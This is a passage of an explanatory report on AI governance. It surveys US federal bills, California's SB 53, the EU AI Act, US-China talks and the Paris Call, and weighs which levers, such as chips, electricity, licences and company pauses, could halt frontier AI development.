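Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI now makes that decision alone and would have to share it with the government, but a company could still train a model and use it internally before asking for approval.

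The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to giving the public control over the pace of AI development, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A developer moving at twice the ordinary pace would make three years of ordinary progress in that time.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason magazine, Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

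OpenAI says it wants binding rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and acknowledged that today "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Lehane also called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

The company has an interest in such rules, because pausing would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to pause as well. Its proposal would apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable models, which would spare small companies a lot of paperwork. Lehane opposes turning safety rules into a policy against open-weight models. But he also expects open models to get closer and closer to today's frontier, so a law with a fixed definition of the frontier could soon leave out models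 as capable as those it was meant to control.

### State and European law

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This gives some legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as Anthropic did in February, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that earns billions.

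SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. The law may therefore not cover some of the most capable models.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

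The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A developer could still leave the European market and go on training the same model elsewhere.

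In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after changing its privacy information and age checks. The authority used its legal power to stop a popular product quickly, but only in one country, and it had no control over OpenAI's research.

### Talks between countries

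Condon reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their September meeting to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's military network, the channel might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country could build.

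The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had accepted that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

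Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that the United States, China and Meta had not signed, nor had Google, one of the closest rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic.

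Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A year is fast for diplomacy, but models have advanced enough in the past year to change which abilities a framework would need to cover.

### Who could stop development?

| Lever | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
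| Chips | The United States, its allies and a few suppliers | Export controls limit China's supply, not that of American developers |
| Electricity | Governments and power companies | Some local governments have blocked new data centres; no known case of cutting off a frontier developer |
| Licences | Governments | California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits in 2023; American developers need no federal licence to release a frontier model |
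| Courts | Judges, when a regulator, company or citizen sues | An antitrust lawsuit followed calls for a joint slowdown |
| Training and release decisions | Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic have both used them |
| Treaties | Governments | No treaty limits how capable AI may become |

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that people can still stop AI development. They show that a company can halt its most advanced work within days, restart it later and survive commercially. Nothing about the pauses suggests that an AI system could have prevented them. Governments could also halt a company's work by cutting off its electricity.

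OpenAI's rivals kept going while it paused training. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. Anthropic was speeding up. OpenAI could control its own models, but its pause gave its rivals a chance to catch up or get further ahead.

OpenAI also paused only to address worries about a particular model or its own security, not to slow AI progress as a whole, and it continued each time once it thought it had adequate safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November to set limits on superintelligence. According to Constantin, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

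They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score based on the same prediction errors as pretraining loss. Perplexity alone would be a weak basis for a limit because it misses most gains from reinforcement learning. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what penalty a company would face for exceeding it.

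Antitrust law could make a voluntary agreement even harder. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk being accused of collusion, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call has helped trigger a lawsuit. Congress could remove this obstacle by allowing developers to coordinate on safety or by requiring all of them to slow down.

The cases therefore support the optimistic view about a single company and the pessimistic view about the industry. The obstacle is political rather than technical, and the US government could remove much of it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American law. Chinese developers would be harder to include in a pause. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind on general tests, so it might catch up if an American pause lasted longer than that. Catching up would probably take longer if Chinese developers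 depend heavily on copying American models, since they would have nothing new to copy during a pause.
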